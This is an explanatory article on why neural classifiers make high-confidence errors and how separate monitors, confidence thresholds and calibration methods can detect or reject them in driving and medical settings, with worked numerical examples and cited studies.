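# Detecting confident misclassifications with monitors in safety-critical classifiers

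## What is a confident misclassification, and what does a monitor do?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. It may sort photographs of road signs by type, or chest X-rays by whether they show pneumonia. Most classifiers today are neural networks trained on examples that people have labelled with the correct class. The network outputs a class and a confidence, which is a number between 0 and 1, and many systems act on a prediction only if its confidence is high enough. A confident misclassification, or confident error, is a wrong prediction that passes this check. A monitor is a separate component that determines, for each input, whether the system may use the prediction of the classifier, which is called the base model. Research on monitors focuses on uses such as automated driving and medical diagnosis, where a wrong prediction can injure someone.

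### Class probabilities, confidence and loss

The last layer of a neural network produces one raw score per class. The softmax function turns these scores into class probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

Here z_k is the raw score for class k, and K is the number of classes. Suppose a sign classifier has three classes and gives scores of 4 for "limit 30", 1 for "limit 80" and 0 for "stop". The softmax function turns these into probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The prediction is "limit 30", and its confidence is the highest class probability, 0.936. The three probabilities add up to 1 even if the image shows a cow instead of a sign, and the formula does not ensure that predictions with a confidence of 0.936 are right 93.6% of the time.

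If the sign actually reads 80, the true-class probability, which is the probability the network gave to the correct class, is only 0.047. Cross-entropy loss is minus the natural logarithm of this probability, which here is 3.07. If the sign had read 30, the loss would have been 0.07. Training adjusts the network's parameters to lower the average loss over the labelled examples.

Loss cleanly separates confident errors from confident successes. A wrong prediction at a confidence of 0.9 or more leaves at most 0.1 for the correct class, so its loss is at least 2.30, while a correct prediction at that confidence has a loss of at most 0.11. But computing the loss requires the correct label, which nobody has when the system must act. A monitor therefore has to estimate from other evidence whether the prediction is wrong.

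### Overconfidence and confident errors

Confidence works as a probability only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its reported probabilities match observed frequencies. In an example from *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), 80 of 100 predictions made at a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. A model is overconfident if its confidence exceeds the true share of correct predictions at that level. One image classifier in *ShiftGuard* (2026) had a mean confidence of 0.981 over 1,000 images and an accuracy of 92.4%. This gap can only be measured across many predictions, because a single prediction is either right or wrong and has no observed frequency to compare with its confidence.

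A confident error, by contrast, is a single event. *FALCON-Discover* (Cenacchi, Cao and Yang, 2026) defines it as a wrong prediction made with confidence at or above a chosen threshold, which is 0.90 in the paper's main experiments. The literature does not always separate confident errors from miscalibration. *Improvement of Rejection for AI Safety through Loss-Based Monitoring*, a 2022 workshop paper by Scholz, Hauer and colleagues, notes that "over-confident" usually means a mismatch between error rate and reported probability. It also applies the word to wrong predictions made with high probability, even where the probabilities match the error rate.

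Miscalibration and confident misclassification can each occur without the other. A model that reports 0.7 and is right 60% of the time is overconfident at that level, but a system with a threshold of 0.9 never acts on those predictions. A well-calibrated model is still expected to make confident errors. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) gives the example of 70% confidence, at which 30% of predictions should be false. At 0.99, a perfectly calibrated model still gets about 10,000 predictions in a million wrong.

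Not all classifiers are overconfident. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found in *Beyond Overconfidence* that newer image models such as ConvNeXt tend to be underconfident on photographs like those they were trained on, though the finding held less clearly for medical images. Underconfident models still make confident errors. If 98% of predictions made with 0.95 confidence are right, 2 in 100 are still wrong, and a confidence threshold below 0.95 will not catch them.

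Average measures of calibration can hide confident errors almost completely. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. Li, Wang and Lu (2026), in *Too Sure to Be Safe*, looked separately at the errors of detectors that classify sequences of computer log messages as normal or anomalous. In one series of small networks, the average confidence of wrong predictions rose from 0.90 to nearly 0.99 as the networks grew, while accuracy stayed above 99.9% and calibration error stayed close to zero. Errors this rare barely affect an average over all predictions.

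A plant-disease classifier gives a rough idea of how common confident misclassifications usually are. *CropCop* (Ahmed and Abbas, 2026) tested it on 16,363 images and reported 252 errors, with a calibration error of 1.58%. Of those errors, 82 had a confidence above 0.95, including 18 above 0.99.

### Rejection, on an invented example

C. K. Chow studied the option to withhold a prediction in pattern recognition as early as 1957. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, describe it as abstaining when a mistake is likely. In *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) writes that the model should in effect answer "I don't know". When a prediction is rejected, the system needs a fallback, such as slowing the car down or passing the X-ray to a doctor.

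The simplest way to reject predictions is to set a threshold on confidence. In an invented example, a base model misclassifies 500 of 10,000 images, and the system accepts only predictions with a confidence of at least 0.9. It rejects 425 wrong predictions and 1,000 correct ones. Of the 8,575 predictions it accepts, 8,500 are correct and 75 are confident errors.

Four quantities describe the outcome. Coverage is the share of inputs on which the system accepts a prediction, here 85.75%. Selective risk is the error rate among accepted predictions, here 75 in 8,575, or 0.87%. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) describes it as the risk of a "silent" failure; an accepted error triggers no warning. The other two quantities are shares of all inputs, including rejected ones. The remaining error rate is the share with an accepted wrong prediction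 (0.75%), and the remaining accuracy rate is the share with an accepted correct one (85%). Scholz and colleagues adapted this pair from a 2020 comparison of uncertainty methods by Henne, Schwaiger and Roscher.

The remaining error rate is selective risk multiplied by coverage, so the two are easy to confuse, but random rejection affects them differently. Randomly rejecting half of the 8,575 accepted predictions would halve the remaining error rate to about 0.37% but leave selective risk at about 0.87%. A system that rejects everything has a remaining error rate of zero but is useless, so the remaining accuracy rate has to be reported too. Both rates also treat a rejected input as harmless. That assumption, which *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) makes explicit, requires a safe backup strategy, such as slowing a vehicle to a stop.

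Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare real systems with an ideal one that accepts every correct prediction before any wrong one. The invented base model makes 9,500 correct predictions, so an ideal selector could accept 8,575 without error. The 75 confident errors are the shortfall from this ideal, and the monitor's job is to reduce it.

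Calibration alone would not detect confident misclassifications. Another base model with the same 95% accuracy could report a confidence of 0.95 for every image. It would be perfectly calibrated, but all its predictions would pass the threshold, including the 500 errors.

### What the monitor's alarms cost

If a monitor examines the 8,575 accepted predictions and catches 45 of the 75 confident errors, its confident-error recall is 60%. If it also rejects 5% of the 8,500 correct predictions, it raises 425 false alarms.

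| Invented example, 10,000 images | No rejection | Threshold of 0.9 | Threshold and monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted, correct | 9,500 | 8,500 | 8,075 |
| Accepted, wrong | 500 | 75 | 30 |
| Coverage | 100% | 85.75% | 81.05% |
| Selective risk | 5.00% | 0.87% | 0.37% |
| Remaining error rate | 5.00% | 0.75% | 0.30% |
| Remaining accuracy rate | 95.00% | 85.00% | 80.75% |

The monitor cuts selective risk by more than half. Only 45 of its 470 alarms are right, about 1 in 10, so it rejects more than nine correct predictions for every error it catches. This doesn't mean the monitor is bad, because it catches about eleven times as many errors as chance would. Rejecting 470 of the accepted predictions at random would have caught about 4.

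The poor ratio comes from the base rate, meaning how common errors are among the predictions that the monitor examines. For every confident error there are about 113 confident correct predictions. Even a small percentage of a very large group outnumbers a large percentage of a tiny one:

share of alarms that are right = (0.60 × 75) / (0.60 × 75 + 0.05 × 8,500) = 45 / 470 ≈ 9.6%

For half of the alarms to be correct at the same recall, the monitor could raise only 45 false alarms. Its false-alarm rate would have to drop from 5% to about 0.5%.

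A better base model lowers the share of alarms that flag real errors. If its developers cut the confident errors from 75 to 15 and the monitor's two rates stay the same, the monitor catches 9 errors and still raises about 425 false alarms, so roughly 1 alarm in 48 flags a real error. The system is safer than before, but almost all the predictions that reach whoever handles the alarms are correct.

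Stefan Axelsson described this problem in computer intrusion detection in 2000 as the base-rate fallacy. *Lev-3B* (Betthauser, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites him for the point that false positives can dominate a stream of alerts even when their rate is small. The paper's own model classifies computer logs. On a logging system absent from its task training, it made 113,021 predictions at a confidence of 0.9 or more, and 2,189 of them (1.94%) were wrong. Recalibrating the probabilities still left 1,913 confident errors. Applied to the original predictions, a monitor with the rates from the invented example, which catches 60% of errors and flags 5% of correct predictions, would catch about 1,300 errors and raise about 5,500 false alarms. Only about 1 alarm in 5 would be right, even though errors are more than twice as common here as in the invented example.

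Whether such a ratio is acceptable depends on the fallback. It is easier to accept when the fallback is capturing a second camera frame, which causes almost no disruption, than when it is an emergency stop on a motorway. Because confident errors are rare, the monitor is also expensive to build. In the invented example, a developer has to label 10,000 images to obtain 75 confident errors to train it on.

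### Where a monitor sits and what it may see

A monitor can run before, beside or after the base model. If the system uses a prediction only when it passes both the confidence threshold and the monitor, the order of the two checks does not change which predictions it uses. The monitor's position does affect how much computation the system needs and what information the monitor can use.

A monitor placed before the base model is a filter. It receives only the input, and the base model never runs on what the filter rejects. Hendrickx and colleagues write that such a filter works with any base model, that developers can add it to an existing system, and that it saves computation. Its weakness is that it receives nothing from the base model, so, they write, designers typically use it only to detect out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike the data that the base model trained on. But a base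 model may classify an unfamiliar input correctly and misclassify a familiar one. A monitor ought to reject any input on which the base model is wrong, familiar or not, which is called an out-of-model-scope input.

Scholz and colleagues also put their monitor in front of the base model, but they reduce much of this weakness through training. They label each of the monitor's training images according to whether the base model's loss on it exceeds a set threshold. In operation the monitor receives only the image, but it has been trained to predict where that particular base model has a high loss. Scholz and colleagues contrast this with anomaly detection based on the data alone, which would flag the same images for two models with different weak points.

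A monitor beside the base model receives the same input at the same time. It has no more information than a filter in front of the base model, but neither component has to wait for the other. The disadvantage is that the base model also runs on inputs that the monitor then rejects.

A monitor placed after the base model can use the input, the predicted class and all the class probabilities. If it has access to the network's interior, it can also use the internal features, which are the intermediate numbers from which the last layer computes its scores. Hendrickx and colleagues point out that a rejector with information from the base model can reject both novel inputs and ambiguous ones, which lie in regions where the model has not captured the relation between input and class. They add that the rejector's quality depends heavily on the signal it uses. The simplest rejector of this type applies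 a threshold to a single number, the model's confidence. Li and colleagues use internal features instead, as does *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026), which argues that the final scores alone are not enough to distinguish confident errors from correct predictions.

Designers can also build rejection into the classifier as an extra output. Training then optimises prediction and rejection together, which can improve both. But this design has no separate monitor, and it requires access to the classifier's training, which a company that buys a finished classifier usually does not have.

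## Why are confident errors more dangerous than hesitant ones?

When a wrong prediction has low confidence, the system uses its fallback, so the only consequence is, for example, that a car slows down unnecessarily or a doctor reads an X-ray that the software was meant to handle. If the same prediction has high confidence, the system acts on it. The prediction is equally wrong in both cases, so the extra danger comes from how other sensors, users and maintainers respond to the confidence.

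### The fallback does not start

Scholz and colleagues call confident errors the worst kind of failure a neural network can produce, because a system that relies on reported confidence gets no signal to leave normal operation. They add that rejecting low-confidence predictions is a modest achievement in a safety-critical system, since nobody would have relied on those predictions anyway. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a survey of monitors for machines such as self-driving cars and surgical robots, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) likewise conclude that designers cannot use raw output scores to detect failures.

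In the invented example from the previous section, the threshold stopped 425 errors and let 75 confident ones through. Let c be the harm from one fallback and H the harm from acting on one wrong prediction. The hesitant errors then do 425c of harm in total, and the confident ones do 75H. The confident errors do more harm once H exceeds about 5.7c, even though there are fewer than a fifth as many of them. The fallback also interrupts 1,000 correct predictions, and counting those raises the break-even point to 19c. If the fallback briefly slows the car and the wrong action is driving through a stop sign, H is far above either figure.

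### A confident sensor can outweigh a correct one

Many systems combine several sources of evidence, commonly by weighting each in proportion to its confidence. Suppose a car has to decide whether an object ahead is a pedestrian or a vehicle, and it is a pedestrian. The camera's classifier gives "vehicle" a probability of 0.99, while a laser scanner's classifier gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.9. Assume that the two classes were equally likely before either measurement and that the two sources err independently.

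Under these assumptions Bayes' rule takes a simple form. Each source's probabilities become odds, and the system multiplies the odds together:

odds for "vehicle" = (0.99 / 0.01) × (0.10 / 0.90) = 99 × 1/9 = 11

probability of "vehicle" = 11 / (11 + 1) ≈ 0.92

The wrong class, "vehicle", gets a combined probability high enough to pass a threshold of 0.9, so the fallback stays off even though one of the two sensors gave the correct class a fairly high probability. If the camera had given "vehicle" only 0.7, the combined odds of "vehicle" would have been 7/3 × 1/9, or about 0.26. The correct class, "pedestrian", would then have ranked first with a probability of 0.79. That is below the threshold, so the car would have gone to its fallback.

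| Camera's probability for the wrong class | Combined with one correct source at 0.9 | Combined with two correct sources at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.55 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

The entries are the final probabilities of the wrong class. When the camera's confidence in the wrong class is 0.99, that class still ends up slightly more probable than the right one, even though two independent sensors are both correct. At 0.999, it ends up much more probable. Small increases in confidence near 1 have a large effect because going from 0.9 to 0.99, for example, multiplies the odds by 11.

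The combination rule is sound if both sources are well calibrated and independent. The camera is then right in 11 of every 12 conflicts like this one, and the pedestrian case is the one it gets wrong. The result is worse if the camera is overconfident. If its predictions at 0.99 are right only 90% of the time, its odds should be 9 to 1 and the conflict should end in a tie, which would start the fallback. The rule instead gives the camera's answer a probability of 0.92, because it uses the reported 0.99. A designer can limit the damage by capping how much any one source counts, but the cap also weakens the camera in the many cases where its high confidence is justified.

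### People follow wrong advice, and confidence can make it worse

Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, give reason to doubt that a person checking a machine's output will reliably catch its errors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images. Each mammogram came with a category supposedly suggested by an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

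The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of images correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Some of that gap exists because correct suggestions helped readers, since the comparison is not with unaided reading. The AI was also simulated, and it was wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate.

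*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) did measure unaided decisions. In the study, 259 clinicians reviewed written cases of patients in acute respiratory failure, which can have several causes at once. For the conditions that the AI got wrong, they chose the right treatment 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time with its predictions. This drop is smaller than the one in the mammography study but easier to interpret.

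Experience may completely protect some readers from being misled by software errors. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at brain scans on which the software had marked aneurysms that were not there. Inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 such readings unremarkable without the software, but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers called 19 of 30 unremarkable both with and without it. The groups are small, however, and even the most experienced mammography readers were affected.

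None of these experiments isolates the effect of confidence. *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) came closer by changing the displayed confidence while keeping the AI's accuracy fixed. The 126 participants chose which of three places a city photograph showed, saw the AI's suggestion with a confidence percentage, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average displayed confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

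| Average displayed confidence | 70% (calibrated) | 80% (overconfident) |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of following wrong advice | 28.2% | 41.3% |
| Gain in accuracy from the AI, percentage points | 11.9 | 7.2 |

Adding ten points to the AI's displayed confidence raised the rate at which people followed its wrong advice by nearly half. Only 26% of participants who saw the overconfident AI noticed that it was overconfident, and most thought its confidence was about right.

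Newer studies find smaller effects in the same direction. In a user experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants rated their confidence in their own decisions from 1 to 7. Their ratings were about a quarter of a point higher when the AI's certainty was high than when it was low. Whether the advice was correct changed their ratings by only about 0.14 points. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a study of breast cancer diagnosis, found that low displayed confidence clearly reduced users' trust and agreement and made them take longer, while high confidence raised trust only slightly. If this holds more widely, displayed confidence affects users mainly as a warning when it is low, and they get no such warning when an error is confident.

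Some evidence suggests that people don't always defer more to a more confident machine. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) showed 373 people the verdicts of a fictitious lie detector at five levels of confidence. People moved further away from the verdicts as confidence rose, especially when the detector judged that someone had lied. The researchers' explanations include the social consequences of calling someone a liar and people's inflated view of their own skill at spotting lies. Neither explanation applies much to classifying road signs or tissue samples, so the study is stronger evidence that deference depends on the task than that confident machines are harmless.

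Teaching people to be wary does not solve the problem either. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told participants about the AI's overconfidence and gave them feedback on every practice task. This time 74% recognised the overconfidence, and participants followed less wrong advice. But they also trusted the AI less and rejected more of its correct advice, so their joint performance with the AI did not improve.

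Rejecting a machine's correct output can be as deadly as trusting a wrong one. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output. The paper also describes an experiment in which 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, identified targets with advice from an algorithm or a human analyst. The cadets were less prone to over-reliance than comparable members of the public, possibly because of their training, though the design cannot prove this. The Vincennes crew needed a way to tell whether this particular output was sound, since general suspicion of the system would have made their mistake more likely.

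### Nobody reviews an error that looks certain

Expert time is expensive, so developers may have people check only the predictions with low confidence. In the invented example, the reviewers would correct 425 errors among the 1,425 rejected predictions but see none of the 75 confident errors. If the developers then retrain the model on the corrected cases, it improves on inputs where its confidence was already low but learns nothing from its confident errors. Those errors are also missing from the developers' statistics, and a random check of 500 accepted predictions would find only about 4 of them.

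In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a lung tissue classifier on 1,357 consecutive patients. They propose that a case skip review by a second pathologist when the model calls the sample malignant with enough confidence. For tissue examined during surgery, 83% of 271 cases would have skipped this review, and 99.1% of those were malignant. That is about 225 cases, including 2 confident errors.

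A first pathologist would still sign off each case, and two errors in 225 may be acceptable given the time saved. But the cases that lose their second reader include every case with a confident error. The researchers also chose the confidence cutoff using the same patients they used to measure the error rate, so the rate could well be higher in new patients.

Asking people to label everything would avoid the blind spot only if they judged independently of the model, but they often start from its output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 people on an AI-assisted labelling task. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably.

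In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) had 51 high-school students mark 50 knee X-rays for arthritis, first alone and then after seeing the output of a deliberately mediocre classifier. According to the public dataset's labels, the output led the students to change 184 wrong answers to right ones and 59 right answers to wrong ones. A panel of radiologists later regraded the images and found 27 of them clear enough to score. By the panel's grades, the classifier helped 61 times and did harm 40 times on those 27 images.

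The panel saw arthritis in two of the X-rays, but the public labels and the classifier's predictions for them were both "healthy". Students agreed with the classifier on these images 51 times, and every one of those answers counted as correct under the public labels. The panel's readers often disagreed with one another, so its grades are not definitive. But if a recorded label does repeat the base model's mistake, the loss on that image is low, and loss-based labelling would teach the monitor to accept the mistaken prediction.

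### Harm depends on which classes the model confuses

The danger of a confident error depends on which class is mistaken for which. If a sign classifier is 99% sure that an 80 speed limit sign reads 70, the passengers lose a few minutes. Sikar, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2024), in *The Misclassification Likelihood Matrix*, contrast classifying a malignant tumour as benign, which can delay treatment the patient needs to survive, with the reverse error, which leads to anxiety and unnecessary procedures. Ferreira and colleagues give an example from emergency braking. The car should stop for a pedestrian but only slow down a little for a moving vehicle, so mistaking a pedestrian for a vehicle is dangerous, while the reverse is mostly a nuisance.

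A better measure of hazard is expected harm, which multiplies the probability of each possible true class by the harm the prediction would cause if that class were correct, then sums the results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that braking too little for a pedestrian does 1,000 units of harm and stopping needlessly for a vehicle does 5. If a calibrated classifier predicts "vehicle" at 0.98 and gives "pedestrian" the remaining 0.02, the expected harm of acting on that prediction is 0.02 × 1,000 = 20. If it predicts "pedestrian" at 0.60 on another input and gives "vehicle" the remaining 0.40, the expected harm is 0.40 × 5 = 2. The confident prediction is ten times as hazardous as the hesitant one, yet a single confidence threshold of 0.9 would accept the first and reject the second.

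Confident-error recall gives every confident error equal weight, so a monitor that catches 60% of them may mostly catch harmless mix-ups between similar signs and miss misclassified pedestrians.

### Where hesitant errors do more harm

Hesitant errors are usually more common than confident ones, as Scholz and colleagues found in experiments with two small networks. On German traffic signs, the base model misclassified 9.5% of the images, and a confidence threshold of 0.8 caught 76% of those errors. On pictures of clothing, a threshold of 0.9 caught 84%. The remaining errors, about a quarter in the first case and a sixth in the second, were confident. A system with no fallback has to act on every prediction, so it would have taken three to five times as many wrong actions because of hesitant errors as because of confident ones. Unless the confident errors were much more severe, the hesitant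 ones would have caused most of the harm.

A fallback also has to receive the model's confidence in some form. Besides their test on consecutive patients, Guo and colleagues ran a randomised trial in which eight pathologists diagnosed 658 cases with and without the model. The model was wrong on 15 cases, all of them in the third where it was least confident. But the pathologists saw only its predictions, not its confidence, and across their 120 readings of those 15 cases, they adopted the wrong prediction 93 times.

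That figure overstates the harm, because in 81 of the 93 readings the same pathologist had also been wrong without the AI. Overall accuracy also rose with the AI, from 83.2% to 91.7%. But nobody saw the model's low confidence in those 15 cases, which might have prompted a second look. For a system like this, showing the confidence or setting a threshold on it takes less work than training a monitor and would probably prevent more errors. A monitor for confident errors becomes worthwhile once a threshold and a working fallback are in place, because every wrong prediction that still gets through is then a confident one.

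## Why does a threshold on the classifier's own confidence miss them?

A confidence threshold would be the best possible rejection rule if the reported confidence were the true probability that the prediction is correct. C. K. Chow derived this rule for character recognition in 1957 and analyzed its tradeoff between errors and rejections in a second paper in 1970. A neural network's confidence can be far from that probability, and applying a threshold does not correct it.

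### Chow's rule

As in the previous section, let c be the harm from one fallback and H the harm from acting on one wrong prediction. Acting on a correct prediction does no harm. If a prediction is correct with probability p, acting on it does (1 − p) × H of harm on average, while rejecting it does c. Rejecting is better whenever

1 − p > c / H

The system should reject a prediction when the probability of an error exceeds the cost of rejecting divided by the cost of an error. If an error costs 100 times as much as a rejection, the ratio is 0.01, so the system should accept only predictions with p above 0.99. Acting on a prediction with p = 0.98 would cost 2c on average, twice as much as rejecting it, while acting on one with p = 0.995 would cost 0.5c.

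The rule is guaranteed to pick the option with the lower expected cost for every input only if p is the true probability. In that case, no other rule can have a lower average cost. Suppose a classifier reports 0.995 for a group of predictions, but only 97% of them are right. The threshold accepts them all at an average cost of 3c, three times the cost of the fallback.

A threshold can miss errors even when the classifier is well calibrated, because errors can be unevenly spread among predictions with the same confidence. Suppose a sign classifier reports 0.995 for 10,000 images and gets 50 of them wrong, so it is perfectly calibrated at that level. Of the errors, 9 are among the 9,000 images taken in clear weather and 41 are among the 1,000 taken in rain. Accepting every prediction costs 50 × 100c = 5,000c. Rejecting the rainy images would cost 1,000c for the fallbacks and 900c for the 9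 remaining errors, or 1,900c in total. A threshold cannot reject only the rainy images, because both groups have the same confidence. The classifier would need multicalibration, which is calibration within each subgroup as well as on average.

### How confident errors arise

One cause is the training objective. Cross-entropy loss approaches zero only as the true-class probability approaches 1, so training can keep lowering the loss on an image after the network has classified it correctly. The easiest way to do this is to scale up the raw scores. Doubling the sign classifier's scores of 4, 1 and 0 from the first section raises its confidence from 0.936 to 0.997. The loss falls from 0.07 to 0.003 if the prediction is correct, but rises from 3.07 to 6.00 if the sign belongs to the second class.

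Once a large network classifies almost all its training images correctly, training rarely penalises large scores, so they keep growing. The network then gives similarly large scores to new images, including those it misclassifies. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues observed this in their 2017 paper on calibration, where one network's loss on test images began to rise while its error rate was still falling.

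Label smoothing counteracts this by lowering the target probability for the correct class. *CNN-Based Retinal OCT Classification* (Sherifi, Halili and Kasa-Halili, 2026) used it to train a network that sorts retinal scans into four classes, lowering the target from 1 to about 0.96. The network classified 95% of 10,933 test images correctly and made 543 errors. Its correct predictions mostly had confidence between 0.4 and 0.98, so Chow's threshold of 0.99 would reject nearly all of the network's predictions.

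Smoothing did not separate the errors from the correct predictions either. The researchers examined eight scans of eyes with abnormal blood vessel growth. The network classified four correctly, with confidences from 0.891 to 0.961, and misclassified the other four, one of them with a confidence of 0.938. Any threshold that rejects this error also rejects at least one of the correct predictions.

Ambiguous and mislabelled data are another source of confident errors. A blurred sign might read 30 with probability 0.6 and 80 with probability 0.4, but the training set usually gives it only one label, and a network that memorises that label gives it a probability near 1. If annotators repeatedly make the same mistake, the network learns it. Wrong labels in the test set instead make correct predictions look like confident errors. When Ahmed and Abbas cleaned their collection of plant photographs,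 they had to set aside 34 images from groups of duplicates with conflicting labels.

Networks can also rely on misleading cues that happen to correlate with the class. Ahmed and Abbas tested how well simple programs could guess the class of a plant photograph from information that has little to do with disease. Random guessing among the 120 classes would be right 0.83% of the time.

| Information available to the program | Accuracy |
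|---|---|
| Technical metadata | 20.6% |
| Borders and framing | 23.7% |
| The image shrunk to 16 × 16 pixels | 30.6% |

If most photographs of one disease have a white border, a network may learn to recognise the border. It will then confidently diagnose that disease in a healthy leaf with a white border. Ordinary testing will not reveal the problem, because the test images come from the same collection and share the cue, which raises the measured accuracy. The errors appear when the photographs come from another source.

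Rare subgroups cause trouble because they contribute little to the average loss that training minimises. The largest class in the plant collection has about 152 times as many images as the smallest. The final model recognised 98.7% of test images in classes with at least 1,000 training images, but only 87.3% in classes with fewer than 100. These figures count errors at every level of confidence. But if a rare case looks like a common class, the network may well give it the high confidence that is justified for the common class. The rainy signs in the example above are such a subgroup, and no class label would identify them.

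Finally, a network can report high confidence on inputs far from anything in its training data. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. These units divide the space of possible inputs into regions, and within each region the raw scores are linear functions of the input. An input multiplied by ever larger numbers eventually enters a region and stays there, and its scores then change in proportion to the distance it moves.

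Suppose there are two classes, and their scores grow by 2 and 1.5 per unit of distance:

| Distance | Lead of the first class | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.993 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.99995 |

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved in 2019 that, under a mild condition on a ReLU network's weights, its confidence approaches 1 as almost any input is scaled further and further from the training data. The theorem shows that nothing in the design of these networks makes confidence fall as inputs become less familiar. It applies only loosely to photographs, because the fixed range of pixel values limits how far an image can be from the training data, and it does not give the confidence for any particular strange image. For images, the researchers proposed a training method that enforces low confidence far from the training data.

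### Temperature scaling seldom changes the order

Temperature scaling, the standard fix for overconfidence, divides every raw score by the same number T, the temperature, before applying the softmax function. A developer chooses T on labelled images outside the training set, usually by finding the value that gives the lowest average loss. With T = 2, the scores 4, 1 and 0 become 2, 0.5 and 0, and the confidence drops from 0.936 to 0.736. The predicted class stays the same because the highest score is still the highest.

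This can make Chow's threshold much more accurate on average. If predictions with a confidence of 0.995 are right only 97% of the time, a good temperature lowers the confidence of most of them to around 0.97, and a threshold of 0.99 then rejects them. But the threshold rejects the correct predictions in that group along with the wrong ones.

To catch a confident error without rejecting many correct predictions, a method must change the order in which confidence ranks the predictions. Suppose a wrong prediction has a confidence of 0.999 and a correct one has 0.97. If rescaling the confidences preserves this order, every threshold that rejects the wrong prediction also rejects the correct one.

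With two classes, temperature scaling never changes the order, because confidence depends only on the difference between the two scores. With three or more classes it can. Rabanser and Papernot give an example with two inputs:

| Raw scores | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| −2, −3, −3 | 0.576 | 0.411 |
| 0, −0.1, −3 | 0.512 | 0.428 |

The first input has two equally strong competitors, and the second has one very close competitor and one weak one. Raising the temperature strengthens the weak competitors of both inputs, but it lowers the first input's confidence more, so their order by confidence reverses. Rabanser and Papernot argue that such swaps are rare because they require finely matched scores. They also cite Galil and colleagues' 2023 study of 523 image classifiers, which found that temperature scaling can improve rejection in practice, though the improvement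 is usually small.

Rabanser's doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), reports figures for CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The "gap" in the table is the difference in accuracy between a perfect rejection rule and the real one, averaged over all coverage levels.

| Method | Small network: calibration error | Small network: gap | WideResNet-50: calibration error | WideResNet-50: gap |
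|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain confidence | 0.142 | 0.086 | 0.066 | 0.031 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.008 | 0.085 | 0.050 | 0.032 |
| Self-adaptive training | 0.116 | 0.081 | 0.046 | 0.028 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.019 | 0.065 | 0.030 | 0.026 |

In the small network, temperature scaling removed about 94% of the calibration error but almost none of the gap. Self-adaptive training, which relabels uncertain images during training, left most of the calibration error in place but reduced the gap a little. The ensemble averages the probabilities of five separately trained networks. It reduced the gap by about a quarter, but it requires training and running all five networks. Networks that agree on easy images often disagree on hard ones, so averaging lowers the confidence of some errors more than that of correct predictions.

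Some calibration methods make the ranking of predictions by confidence worse. Histogram binning replaces all confidences within a range, such as 0.9 to 1, with a single value. That value may match the observed accuracy, but the system can then only choose randomly among the predictions in that range.

### The gap between a real and a perfect rule

A perfect rejection rule accepts every correct prediction before any wrong one. If the base model has an accuracy of a and the system accepts a share k of inputs, the perfect rule's accuracy on accepted predictions is

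1, if k is at most a

a / k, if k is greater than a

In the first section's invented example, a perfect rule would accept no errors at the threshold's coverage, so the gap there equals the selective risk, 0.87 percentage points. The base model is 95% accurate, so at 98% coverage even a perfect rule would have to accept some errors, and its accuracy on accepted predictions would be only 0.95 / 0.98 = 96.9%.

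Rabanser and Papernot prove that, with high probability, the gap measured on a test set is no larger than the sum of several terms:

gap ≤ Bayes noise + approximation error + ranking error + statistical noise + residual slack

| Term | What it measures | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes noise | How often even the best possible classifier would be wrong on the accepted inputs | Cleaner or repeated labels, but only in part |
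| Approximation error | How far the base model falls short of the best possible classifier on the accepted inputs | A larger or better base model |
| Ranking error | The accuracy lost by accepting the wrong inputs | Scores that use internal features or several networks |
| Statistical noise | Chance variation from measuring on a limited number of inputs | More test data |
| Residual slack | Imperfect training and differences between training and deployment conditions | Better optimisation and adaptation to new conditions |

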